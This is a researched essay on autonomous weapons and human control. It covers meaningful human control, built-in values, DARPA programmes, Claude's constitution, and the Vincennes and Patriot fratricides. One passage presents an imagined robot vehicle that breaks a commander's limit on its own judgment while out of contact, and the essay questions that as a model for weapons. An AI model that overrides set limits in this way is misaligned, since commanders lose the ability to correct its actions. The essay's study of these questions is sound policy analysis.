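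Heller thinks this argument depends on a romantic picture of war in which most killing happens face to face. A gunner who shells a map square at night doesn't know who is there and can't weigh the value of their lives. If his victims suffer no special wrong, it is hard to say why the victims of an autonomous weapon do. Schwarz and Renic answer a similar example: a soldier who can't see his target still understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it. That is a real difference between the gunner and the machine, but it may not matter much to the victim.

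Heller's other objection is harder to answer. Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity alone must reject them even if they would save lives. Suppose human crews would kill ten civilians in an operation and autonomous weapons would kill six. A defender of the dignity argument would have to explain to the four people spared why it would have been more respectful for human crews to kill them. The defender can reply that states forbid torture whatever it might achieve. But a torture victim suffers something he would otherwise be spared, while the six civilians die in much the same way whether a person or a machine fires.

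The argument from dignity is strongest when a weapon targets people by matching them to a profile, and weakest when it attacks a radar or an unmanned boat. A profile consists of a few measurements, and nobody considers anything else about the person before he is killed. The same is true when software puts a man's name on a list and an officer approves the list without reading it, so anyone who takes dignity seriously should also object to some decision-support systems.

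### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to turn these arguments into a rule came from Article 36, a British campaign group. The group introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Article 36 held that a machine should never apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not exercising that control.

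Definitions have multiplied since. Hepworth and colleagues draw on two earlier reviews to list what most of them share:

- Operators have enough training, and clear enough information, to make informed decisions.
- They can step in, and have time to understand what is happening before they do.
- Engineers have tested the system thoroughly, and it behaves predictably.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

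The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely in 2018. As Liu and Xu explain, they started from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They turned this into two conditions for machines. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts that they may rightly be held responsible for it.

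A land mine can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. The soldier who buries it knows exactly how it works and knows that people will blame him for what it does. But the mine responds to weight, so it will go off under a child just as it would under an enemy soldier.

Suppose a ship's gun reliably holds its fire when civilian boats are near, as its navy wants, but the engineers who understood it have retired and the crew had one afternoon of training. The gun satisfies the tracking condition, but its behaviour doesn't trace back to anyone who understands it.

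Having a person at the trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. This makes the account more demanding than a rule requiring human approval, but also harder to apply. Tracking depends on whose reasons count, and a general, a parliament and the people living near the target may want different things from the same weapon.

### Limits instead of approvals

The International Committee of the Red Cross published a more practical proposal in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, restrict the area, duration and number of attacks, and keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

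These limits control a weapon that fires too fast for anyone to approve each shot, because they reduce what it can encounter. Suppose a civilian object that the weapon would mistake for its target appears, on average, once every 100 hours in each 100 square kilometres. If a commander lets the weapon search 100 square kilometres for twenty minutes, it has about a one in 300 chance of meeting such an object. If he lets the same weapon, with the same reaction time, search 10,000 square kilometres for ten hours, he should expect it to meet ten.

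People can also supervise a weapon more easily while it searches for a target than while it attacks. Nobody can veto a dive that takes five seconds, but an operator who learns that a convoy of refugees is approaching can end a twenty-minute search. This requires a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam.

A commander looking for mobile launchers across a whole province may find a weapon nearly useless if the limits confine it to a small area for twenty minutes. And although the limits reduce the expected number of mistakes, they don't give anyone a chance to catch a particular one, so they would not satisfy Heyns, who wanted a fresh human decision each time.

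### Control spread over many people

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose their targets, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the last person in the process, and that control belongs to the organisation as a whole. By the time a pilot takes off on a planned air strike, analysts, lawyers and planners have done most of the targeting work. The pilot may fly above the clouds to coordinates they supplied and know little about what is below. If he lacks meaningful control, so did many pilots before anyone worried about autonomous weapons.

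An author at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law takes a similarly broad view, that human control consists of all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

This describes modern targeting better than the image of one officer deciding when to fire, and it weakens the demand for a human at the moment of firing. It also shows how people can gradually lose control. Each person in a long process can assume that somebody else did the checking, and software that takes over the analysts' work may remove the only people who looked closely at the target.

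Hepworth and colleagues go further and would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander explains what he wants and why and lets his subordinates work out how. A machine would receive a mission, a purpose and some limits, and act by itself within them. They argue that direct control loses the speed that makes autonomy useful and fails when the enemy cuts the radio link.

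Their worked example is an imaginary robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle asks for permission, but it is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier's life. The commander approves the decision when the message reaches him.

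This seems sensible for an ambulance, but it is much less reassuring as a model for a weapon, because the machine overrode a limit when nobody could correct it. A commander can't usefully approve a strike after it has killed someone. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a commander and a machine cannot have the mutual trust that a commander has with his officers. A subordinate who goes beyond his orders also knows that he may have to justify himself afterwards. For meaningful human command to work with lethal force, some limits must hold even when the machine calculates that breaking them would serve the mission.

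### What the public accepts

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often appeal to public conscience, which the law of war includes as a source of protection in cases that treaties don't cover. The best recent evidence on public conscience comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

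Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the machine's role grew from offering analysis to acting by itself. Respondents also rated their agreement with several statements of principle. The table gives the average answers in four of the countries.

| | UK | Germany | US | Taiwan |
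|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI studies satellite images to find supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |
| Agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control | 6.13 | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.71 |

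The system that kills without human intervention was rated lowest in all nine countries, which supports the case for keeping humans in the decision. But its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. The same public agreed almost completely with a statement that used the word "never", yet found a machine that does what the statement forbids roughly acceptable. Some respondents may have seen the statement as an ideal and the weapon as protection against an enemy who doesn't share that ideal. Taiwan, which faces a much stronger neighbour, showed the smallest drop of the four between the first use and the last.

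Jungherr and colleagues also looked at what predicts support. Across all six uses combined, opposition to lethal autonomy on principle made almost no difference. People who expected AI to benefit society were much more favourable, and people with hawkish views on military force were somewhat more so. For the fully autonomous weapon alone, opposition on principle did matter, but belief in AI's benefits predicted the answers about four times as strongly.

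Nearly a quarter of the survey's British respondents gave no rating for the autonomous weapon, so the average describes only those who had a view. The survey also described the weapon as a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled opposition would have mattered more if they had asked about a weapon built for attack.

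## The case for building values in before use

People who expect speed to push humans out of military decisions and people who insist that humans stay both focus on the moment of attack. A third group focuses on the period before it. A crew with twenty seconds to answer a missile, or an officer with eighteen seconds to check a target, cannot think hard about right and wrong, so somebody has to do that thinking beforehand and build the result into the machine.

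Any machine that selects targets acts on somebody's priorities, even if they are only those of the engineer who set its matching threshold. Designers can't leave values out, so they might as well choose them openly.

Armed forces already do something similar with people. A soldier at a checkpoint who has half a second to decide whether to shoot at a car acts on his drill, his rules of engagement and his upbringing, without reasoning through the principle of distinction. If he kills a family, a competent inquiry will examine his training as well as his conduct. The comparison favors the machine, because the soldier also draws on a lifetime of experience that nobody had to specify. But it weakens the objection that a value settled in advance can never amount to moral judgment, since soldiers rely on such values all the time.

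People may also deliberate better beforehand, when lawyers, engineers and officers can spend months on a question, ask for more evidence and overrule one another without being under fire. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI in high-stakes decisions such as who gets a kidney, describes a system that reasons the way its user would want to if given "sufficient time and information". An officer with 120 targets waiting has neither, so a machine that followed his considered views might act more in line with his values than he would at the end of a shift.

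A state that uses such a machine must therefore settle its values first, but it doesn't follow that the state may use the machine. If people can't anticipate the situation well enough even with months of thought, it may be right not to deploy the weapon. The case for building values in before use therefore depends on how people would put values into a machine and how much those values can cover.

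### One number, chosen months earlier

Imagine a system that gives every possible strike a score:

score = V − *w* × D

V is the military value of the target, D is the number of civilian deaths the system predicts, and *w* is the weight its designers give to each death. The system strikes if the score is above zero. It detects a rocket launcher with a value of 10 where a strike would probably kill four civilians.

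| | *w* = 2 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current data: four expected deaths** | 10 − 8 = 2, strike | 10 − 12 = −2, hold fire | 10 − 400 = −390, hold fire |
| **Old data: no expected deaths** | 10 − 0 = 10, strike | 10 − 0 = 10, strike | 10 − 0 = 10, strike |

With current data, the four civilians die if *w* is 2 and live if it is 3, although the launcher and its neighbours are the same in both cases. The moral decision is the choice of *w*, which somebody made months earlier, perhaps on another continent.

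That decision also has much larger consequences than an officer's approval of a single strike. If the force meets a hundred such launchers in a campaign, setting *w* to 2 instead of 3 means a hundred more strikes and about 400 more expected civilian deaths. This is a good reason to discuss *w* at length.

The meeting would also have to cover V. With *w* fixed at 3, a staff that wants more strikes can raise the value of a launcher from 10 to 20, and the score becomes 20 − 12 = 8. An inspector who checked only *w* would miss the change. The formula also treats four near-certain deaths the same as a one-in-ten chance of hitting a shelter with forty people inside, because both come to four expected deaths. Designers who think the second case is worse have to add another term.

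The bottom row of the table shows a different kind of failure. Families have moved back into the street since the last picture, but the system still predicts no deaths, so it strikes whatever *w* is. If the old data showed one civilian instead of four, any *w* above 10 would stop the strike, but it would also stop every other strike on a launcher where the system correctly predicted a single death. A better remedy for bad data than a high *w* is a rule that the system may not strike on a picture more than, say, a day old, and people have to think of that rule in advance too.

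### Rules that the machine checks before firing

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. In 2009, with US Army funding, he and two colleagues demonstrated an *ethical governor* in a simulation. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between a drone's weapons and the part of the drone that proposes actions, and it can block a proposed attack.

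The governor receives the proposed action, the sensors' classification of each possible target with a measure of certainty, and any outside intelligence. It also has two stores of rules. A permanent one holds the law of war, and changing it takes special two-key permission. A temporary one holds the rules of engagement for the mission. Before anything else happens, someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then runs its checks in a fixed order:

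1. Is the system certain enough about what the target is? People set the required level before the mission. If the system falls short, it can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. Does any prohibition apply, such as the one on attacking hospitals? A single prohibition blocks the attack. If an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the system asks friendly troops to take him prisoner.
3. Do the rules of engagement require an attack? If they don't, the system holds fire.
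4. Can any available weapon, released from any available position, destroy the target without too much civilian harm?

The third check partly addresses critics' fear that machines would shoot whenever the law allows it. A drone with this governor never fires merely because the law permits it. But when the mission's rules require an attack, the drone cannot choose to spare a sleeping enemy, as a human soldier might.

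In one simulated test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The underlying controller proposed an attack, as it did for every identified enemy in these tests. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as cultural property.

In another case, a convoy had stopped near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

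Two earlier choices put the taxi at risk. Arkin and his colleagues had written a table of how much civilian harm was acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. Level one allowed none, level two a little, levels three and four a moderate amount, and level five a lot. The convoy was at level two. If they had written "forbidden" in that cell, the program would have rejected the bomb and looked for a less powerful weapon.

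They had also decided that the program should start with the most effective weapon, find the release point where it would do the least harm, and try a less powerful weapon only if that harm was still unacceptable. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb was 90 percent effective against a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile was 20 percent effective and endangered them within 20 feet. Because the program found an acceptable release point for the bomb, it never considered the missile. The people in the taxi might have been safe if the program had used the same laws and the same table but tried the least dangerous weapon first. A lawyer reviewing the governor would need to read the search procedure as well as the list of prohibitions.

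The governor also depends on its first check. Arkin's team assumed that machines would one day identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle. If the drone mistakes a line of delivery vans for a convoy, the governor will be applying its rules to false information, even if it applies them all correctly.

The governor's stored rules can also go out of date. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a similar but newer design for AI agents in general. A registry would tie each system to an identifiable legal person, and software would check each act against machine-readable legal instruments that reflect the law in force at the time. They also apply the idea to military mission plans, with an accountable officer in the chain of command, though they list defence use among the limits of their design.

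### Copying the choices of trusted people

Rules are hardest to write where experts disagree. When the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2022), announced its In the Moment programme, it observed that two seasoned commanders may make different decisions in the same situation. The programme measures how a trusted person decides and builds an algorithm that decides in a similar way, rather than trying to find the right answer. Matt Turek of DARPA explains in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024) that the programme studies whether people are more willing to delegate to a machine that shares their values and attitude to risk, whereas engineers usually assume that people will trust a machine with a low error rate.

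Researchers began with triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many wounded. DARPA (2023) planned to start with small units in harsh conditions and move on to mass-casualty disasters. It assigned different contractors to measure people and to build algorithms.

To describe how someone decides, researchers need questions on which reasonable people differ. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray et al., 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios, written by cognitive scientists, that cover six attributes. Each answer shows a high or low level of an attribute. Someone high in *protocol focus* follows the rules even when that seems to waste time, and someone high in *continuing care* stays with the current patient when a new one arrives. The other attributes are fairness, risk aversion, utilitarianism (saving the most people) and *moral desert* (favouring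 patients who have behaved well).

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) turns such a profile into numbers between 0 and 1. Kitware, which builds the algorithms, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and that simple arithmetic then selects the option closest to the profile.

*ALIGN* (2025) describes a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt. An unsteered model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse, while a model steered towards high moral desert treats the other person first.

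With invented ratings, the arithmetic might work like this. Treating the thief first scores 0.1 for moral desert, and treating the other person first scores 0.9. A medic with a profile of 0.8 is 0.7 away from the first option and 0.1 away from the second, so the algorithm treats the other person first. For a medic at 0.3, the distances are 0.2 and 0.6, so the thief goes first.

The same approach could in principle produce a value for *w*. An officer would decide whether to strike each of a series of imaginary launchers, all worth 10, with different numbers of civilians nearby. If he approves the strike at three expected deaths and refuses it at four, his *w* is between 2.5 and about 3.3. A colleague who approves at one death and refuses at two has a *w* between 5 and 10. Even if both officers are experienced and conscientious, the method cannot determine which of them the machine should copy.

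Hu and colleagues used prompts instead of retraining their models. They described an attribute, asked the model for five answers as someone high in it and five as someone low in it, and counted the second set against the first. A unit could therefore change the machine's values in minutes. That would help a commander whose mission has changed, but it would also let him skip the months of discussion that were supposed to make early deliberation better.

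The British defence laboratory Dstl has tried the approach with military medics. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how researchers measured the medics' priorities in desktop exercises and virtual reality in October 2025. They then showed each medic the decisions of a supposed fellow medic, which was actually an AI that either matched those priorities or clashed with them, and asked whether they would delegate to it. The participants learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

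Willingness to delegate is a questionable goal, though. Among other priorities, Dstl measured whether a medic favours patients from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable. A medic who strongly favours them may happily trust a machine that does the same. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an aligned machine would still need some rules that no personal profile could override.

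### Principles in plain language

A list of prohibitions or six numbers can specify little about how a planning assistant should answer thousands of different questions. Developers of language models have therefore begun to train them on written principles. In the best-documented example, which is civilian, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and why.

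Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company has Claude generate training material from the constitution, including conversations in which its principles matter, suitable replies, and rankings of possible replies. A military developer could use the same method to train a planning assistant that should be honest when its information is old. The developer would write down that principle and the reason for it. The model would then generate many requests to which the principle applies, such as an officer asking whether to strike a depot, and several replies to each. One reply might simply recommend the strike, while another adds that the latest picture is nine days old and the school next door may have reopened. The model would rank the second reply higher because it fits the principle better, and training would make such replies more likely.

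If this works, it helps with the problem that no value of *w* could solve. The formula cannot represent doubt about its data, but a language model's output can include a reason for doubt that nobody listed.

Askell and colleagues argue that clear rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, violations easier to spot and the model harder to manipulate, but that rules can fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. Judgment adapts better but is harder to predict and test. They prefer judgment for most purposes and keep a few absolute rules for cases where a mistake would be severe. Few mistakes are as severe as an error in a lethal strike, so by their reasoning a military system should probably rely on fixed rules more than a civilian assistant does.

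They also warn that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong general lesson. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person asking, may learn to protect itself instead of caring about people. Similarly, a targeting assistant that must attach a warning about civilians to every answer might learn to treat the warning as a formality.

A constitution used to train a model doesn't necessarily cover war. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and it also has specialised models that don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that US Central Command used Claude for work that included identifying targets during the 2026 strikes on Iran, and that Anthropic's limits on such uses were in its contracts, not in the constitution. The principles a model is trained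 on and the conditions on its sale are separate safeguards, so a government can renegotiate the conditions without changing the principles.

### Measuring readiness

Whichever method designers choose, a commander needs to know how the finished system behaves. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which builds no weapons, tries to measure this. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asked for a benchmark that measures how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act properly in it. The benchmark was modelled on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature an invention is.

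The benchmark starts from the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors have to translate these into observable behaviour. They also need what DARPA calls "test ports", which give testers access to the system's intermediate steps as well as its final decision. Without that access, testers can't tell whether a drone held fire because it detected a child or because it failed to detect the target.

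DARPA set numerical goals for the benchmark. In the first phase, it had to measure 80 percent of the test scenarios correctly and return the right level in 68 percent of trials when testers varied the conditions slightly. Both goals rose to 95 percent in the second phase. DARPA (2024) quotes the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, as saying, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

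Kitware, one of the seven contractors, also works on In the Moment. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded project involving Kitware, shows how the scoring can work. It breaks the five principles down into 135 measurements. A language model turns a written scenario into simulator settings, other software produces thousands of variations, and the system records what the drone detects and decides as it flies them.

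Each measurement has a difficulty from 0 to 100, set by the easiest condition in the scenario. If the drone's altitude rates 50 but the light rain rates only 20, the difficulty is 20, because success shows only that the drone can cope at that level. Diller and colleagues illustrate how these difficulties produce a score with three measurements rated 30, 80 and 50. A drone that passes all three gets a score of 30, the lowest of them, with 100 percent confidence. If it fails the easiest on its second run, its score rises to 50, the lowest difficulty it passed, while its confidence falls to about 67 percent. An official who looked only at the scores would think the drone had done better on the second run, when it had done worse. Averaging the two runs gives a score of 40 and a confidence of 83 percent.

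It is also debatable whether such numbers measure ethics. In one of the project's examples, difficulty rises with rain, fog and altitude, which make a vehicle harder to see without making the ethical decision harder. Diller and colleagues did vary the number of civilians and their distance from the target. DARPA goes further in its call, asking for scenarios with deceptive enemies and orders that create real dilemmas.

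Even so, testing of this kind can find faults before anyone gets hurt. The simulated drone in *REBAR* was good at its task but poor at leaving targets unmarked when bystanders were near, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it where bystanders are likely.

### What early decisions gain and lose

A machine applies the same *w* at the end of a long night as at the beginning, unaffected by fatigue or a desire for revenge. But it also repeats its mistakes. If one of fifty officers misunderstands a rule, about a fiftieth of the decisions suffer, whereas the same misunderstanding in the program that replaces them would affect every decision.

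Early decisions can also leave a better record. Investigators can find out who chose 2 instead of 3 and what evidence they had, which is more than they would learn from an officer trying to remember twenty seconds of a busy shift. Arkin's governor stores a plain-language reason with every prohibition, and the logs in *REBAR* help testers tell whether a drone misperceived the scene or reasoned wrongly about it. Explanations from language models deserve less confidence. When Hu and colleagues combined several answers from a model, they randomly chose an explanation from those that supported the winning answer. That explanation gives a possible justification for the decision, but not necessarily its cause.

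The main loss from building values in before use is the ability to respond to something nobody foresaw. Say the people of a village flee in army lorries that retreating soldiers have left behind. The system has learned that army lorries in a column are a military target, so it counts no civilians. A person watching the same video might see mattresses and goats on the lorries and hesitate. Designers could add that case to the training data, but only after someone has thought of it. They could also give the machine more freedom to interpret what it sees, but then they would know less about what it will do, and the months of deliberation would determine less of its behaviour.

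The enemy can also exploit a fixed rule. If he learns that *w* is 2, he knows that five civilians next to a launcher worth 10 will protect it. Keeping *w* secret reduces that danger but also prevents the public from examining the decision.

### Replacing approval, or adding to it

Some people turn to built-in values because, like Hill and Gerras, they expect human approval to disappear. The second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025 and added cybersecurity to triage. According to Kitware, this phase aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation". Its goal is for people to prefer the aligned system to a baseline 85 percent of the time, up from 60. Turek had earlier said in Defence Connect's *DARPA developing medical response artificial intelligence* that he expected the research to support both fully automated decisions and ones that a person can override.

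Others want both built-in values and human approval. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026) recommend meaningful human control, limits built into the design, and oversight throughout a system's life. Anthropic trains values into its model but has also proposed contract terms that keep a person in the "kill chain", the steps that lead to a lethal strike, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026). In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues similarly rank respect for human oversight above the model's other ethical principles because training is imperfect and may have produced bad values that nobody has noticed.

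Anyone who wants built-in values to replace approval has to show that the machine does at least as well alone as with a reviewer, while those who want to keep approval as well have to show that the reviewer still catches something.

Built-in values can give reviewers more time for each target. If a strict value of *w* removes 970 of the 1,000 targets that a program produces in an hour, five officers can divide the remaining 30 and spend ten minutes reviewing each one.

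How much the officers' review then adds depends on whether they have information the program lacks. Suppose the program makes 100 mistakes, the built-in checks stop 80, and the officers catch 60 percent of the remaining 20, so eight get through. If the officers are looking at the same old photograph that misled the program, they may catch none of the 20.

When a missile is twenty seconds away, someone who insists on both must either give up the weapon or accept that people will exercise their control earlier, when they choose its settings and decide where and for how long to switch it on.

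## Weapons that must act within seconds

The argument that speed forces people out of decisions is strongest for ships defending against missiles that fly just above the waves. Because the Earth curves, a radar 15 metres above the water can't detect a missile 5 metres above it until the two are about 25 kilometres apart. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, then reaches the ship in about 83 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second reaches it in about 28 seconds.

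The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose their interceptor averages 600 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away, so that the wreckage doesn't strike the ship. They must launch within 73 seconds of detecting the slower missile, or within 22 seconds of detecting the faster one. A careful crew will want time for a second shot in case the first misses. If they need three seconds to see whether it missed, they must launch the first interceptor within 64 seconds of detecting the slower missile, or within 6 seconds of detecting the faster one.

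An officer with 64 seconds to respond can read a screen and ask a question, but 6 seconds is only long enough to press a button without judging what he is shooting at. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, a crew that deals with them one at a time has only 16 seconds for each.

### What people set beforehand

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is the last defence against a missile that gets past the ship's other defences. When its search radar detects an object, its computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its speed is within a set range, and whether its path could hit the ship. If all three are true, a second radar tracks the object and the gun fires. The radar also tracks the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until they hit the target. The gun is effective only over the last kilometre and a half or so, which a missile flying just below the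 speed of sound covers in about five seconds and one flying at more than twice the speed of sound covers in less than two.

Nobody can approve each burst within seconds. The crew decides beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself, which speeds count as a threat, and in which directions it must never shoot. These settings classify objects by how they move and do not distinguish friendly ones from hostile ones. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the nearby frigate Jarrett fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

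Aegis defends a much larger area with missiles, and its crew can give it more detailed instructions. Officers write rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, that combine an object's speed, height, distance, direction and response to identification signals. When an object matches a rule, Aegis may just alert the crew, or it may prepare a shot and wait for a person to approve it, depending on the setting. In the most automatic setting, it launches a missile unless someone stops it.

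A well-written rule can make Aegis's automatic setting fairly safe. If the system may fire by itself only at objects that fly below 50 metres, approach the ship and exceed 250 metres per second, it will not fire at an airliner at 4,000 metres, however tired the crew is. But whoever writes the rule has to take airliners into account.

### The Vincennes

The cruiser USS Vincennes was equipped with Aegis when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, but people decided to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct their actions almost second by second.

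Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes and another American ship were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. The Vincennes's Aegis system detected the plane 47 nautical miles away, and about seven minutes later two American missiles destroyed it, killing all 290 people on board.

The first mistake was misidentifying the plane. Aircraft answer radio queries with a code, and the Vincennes had a device that read these codes at one distance at a time. The operator had to adjust that distance by hand as an aircraft moved. He left it set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, and the device registered a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. He reported an F-14 fighter, although the airliner transmitted a civilian code throughout.

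The captain, Will Rogers, had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that equipment fell over in the control room. When an officer jumped up and said the plane might be commercial, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

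In the last half-minute before the decision, a sailor reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although his own display showed it climbing. The plane rose from about 11,200 feet at 16 miles away to 12,000 feet at 14 miles and nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The officer responsible for air defence passed the report to Rogers without checking it, and later explained that he "had no reason to doubt" it. Military doctors suggested that the sailor, already certain that he was tracking a fighter, had unconsciously changed the data to fit that belief, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

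The ship's large screens didn't show height, but the air-defence officer had a small display in front of him that did. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the officer that the plane was climbing. So the officer had time to make the most important check, but he lacked a reason to make it.

The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. That is good evidence against assuming that a person in the loop makes a weapon safer, but it doesn't prove that the ship would have done better without one. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. In automatic mode, the outcome would have depended on the firing rule. Aegis would not have fired on the airliner if the rule forbade firing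 at climbing aircraft with civilian codes. If the rule was to destroy any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles, Aegis would have fired about a minute and a half earlier than Rogers did, because he had announced that he would shoot at that distance but then waited.

Crist thought the false report might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that knowing the correct altitude would have changed the decision, since a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

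The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same plane. Some of the crew thought the plane was carrying pilgrims, and the captain decided that it was no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft. His decision was easier because the airliner was not heading for his ship, but he judged correctly with the same few minutes and a less advanced ship.

The Vincennes created part of the time pressure it faced. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a history from an American association that records diplomats' memories, the cruiser was pursuing the gunboats in Iranian territorial waters. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the fight and for letting an airliner fly into it. He defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf by citing Iran's Silkworm missiles, whose flight time he put at "a matter of seconds". The crew had several minutes, however,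 to decide whether the airliner was a threat.

Investigators also used the tapes to correct the official account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would change its displays but discipline nobody. The investigators wanted the large screens to be able to show height and the code reader to follow an aircraft automatically, and engineers could have made both changes before the ship sailed.

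### The Patriots

Fifteen years later the US Army had nearly the opposite problem. Its Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, have two modes. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless a person stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the system's automatic mode from Safeguard, which was designed to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where nearly everything that approached would be hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this change in a paper he wrote the following year.

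During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery shot it down. Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any launch. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own sensor, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

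The officer who gave that order was formally in the loop, since nothing could fire until he gave it. He either didn't know or had forgotten what it would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly hit every one. None of them caused any damage. There were also some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so Patriot's two mistakes amounted to about one per 20,000 friendly flights. But US batteries engaged only 11 targets in the whole war, so the same two mistakes made up 18 percent of their engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, two mistakes would have been about 0.2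 percent. A system can therefore be accurate enough for a massive missile attack and still be dangerous when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

The Board named three weaknesses. The equipment that distinguishes friends from enemies had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The Board recommended more control for operators, and safe corridors for returning aircraft that would protect pilots even when the crew had no time to think.

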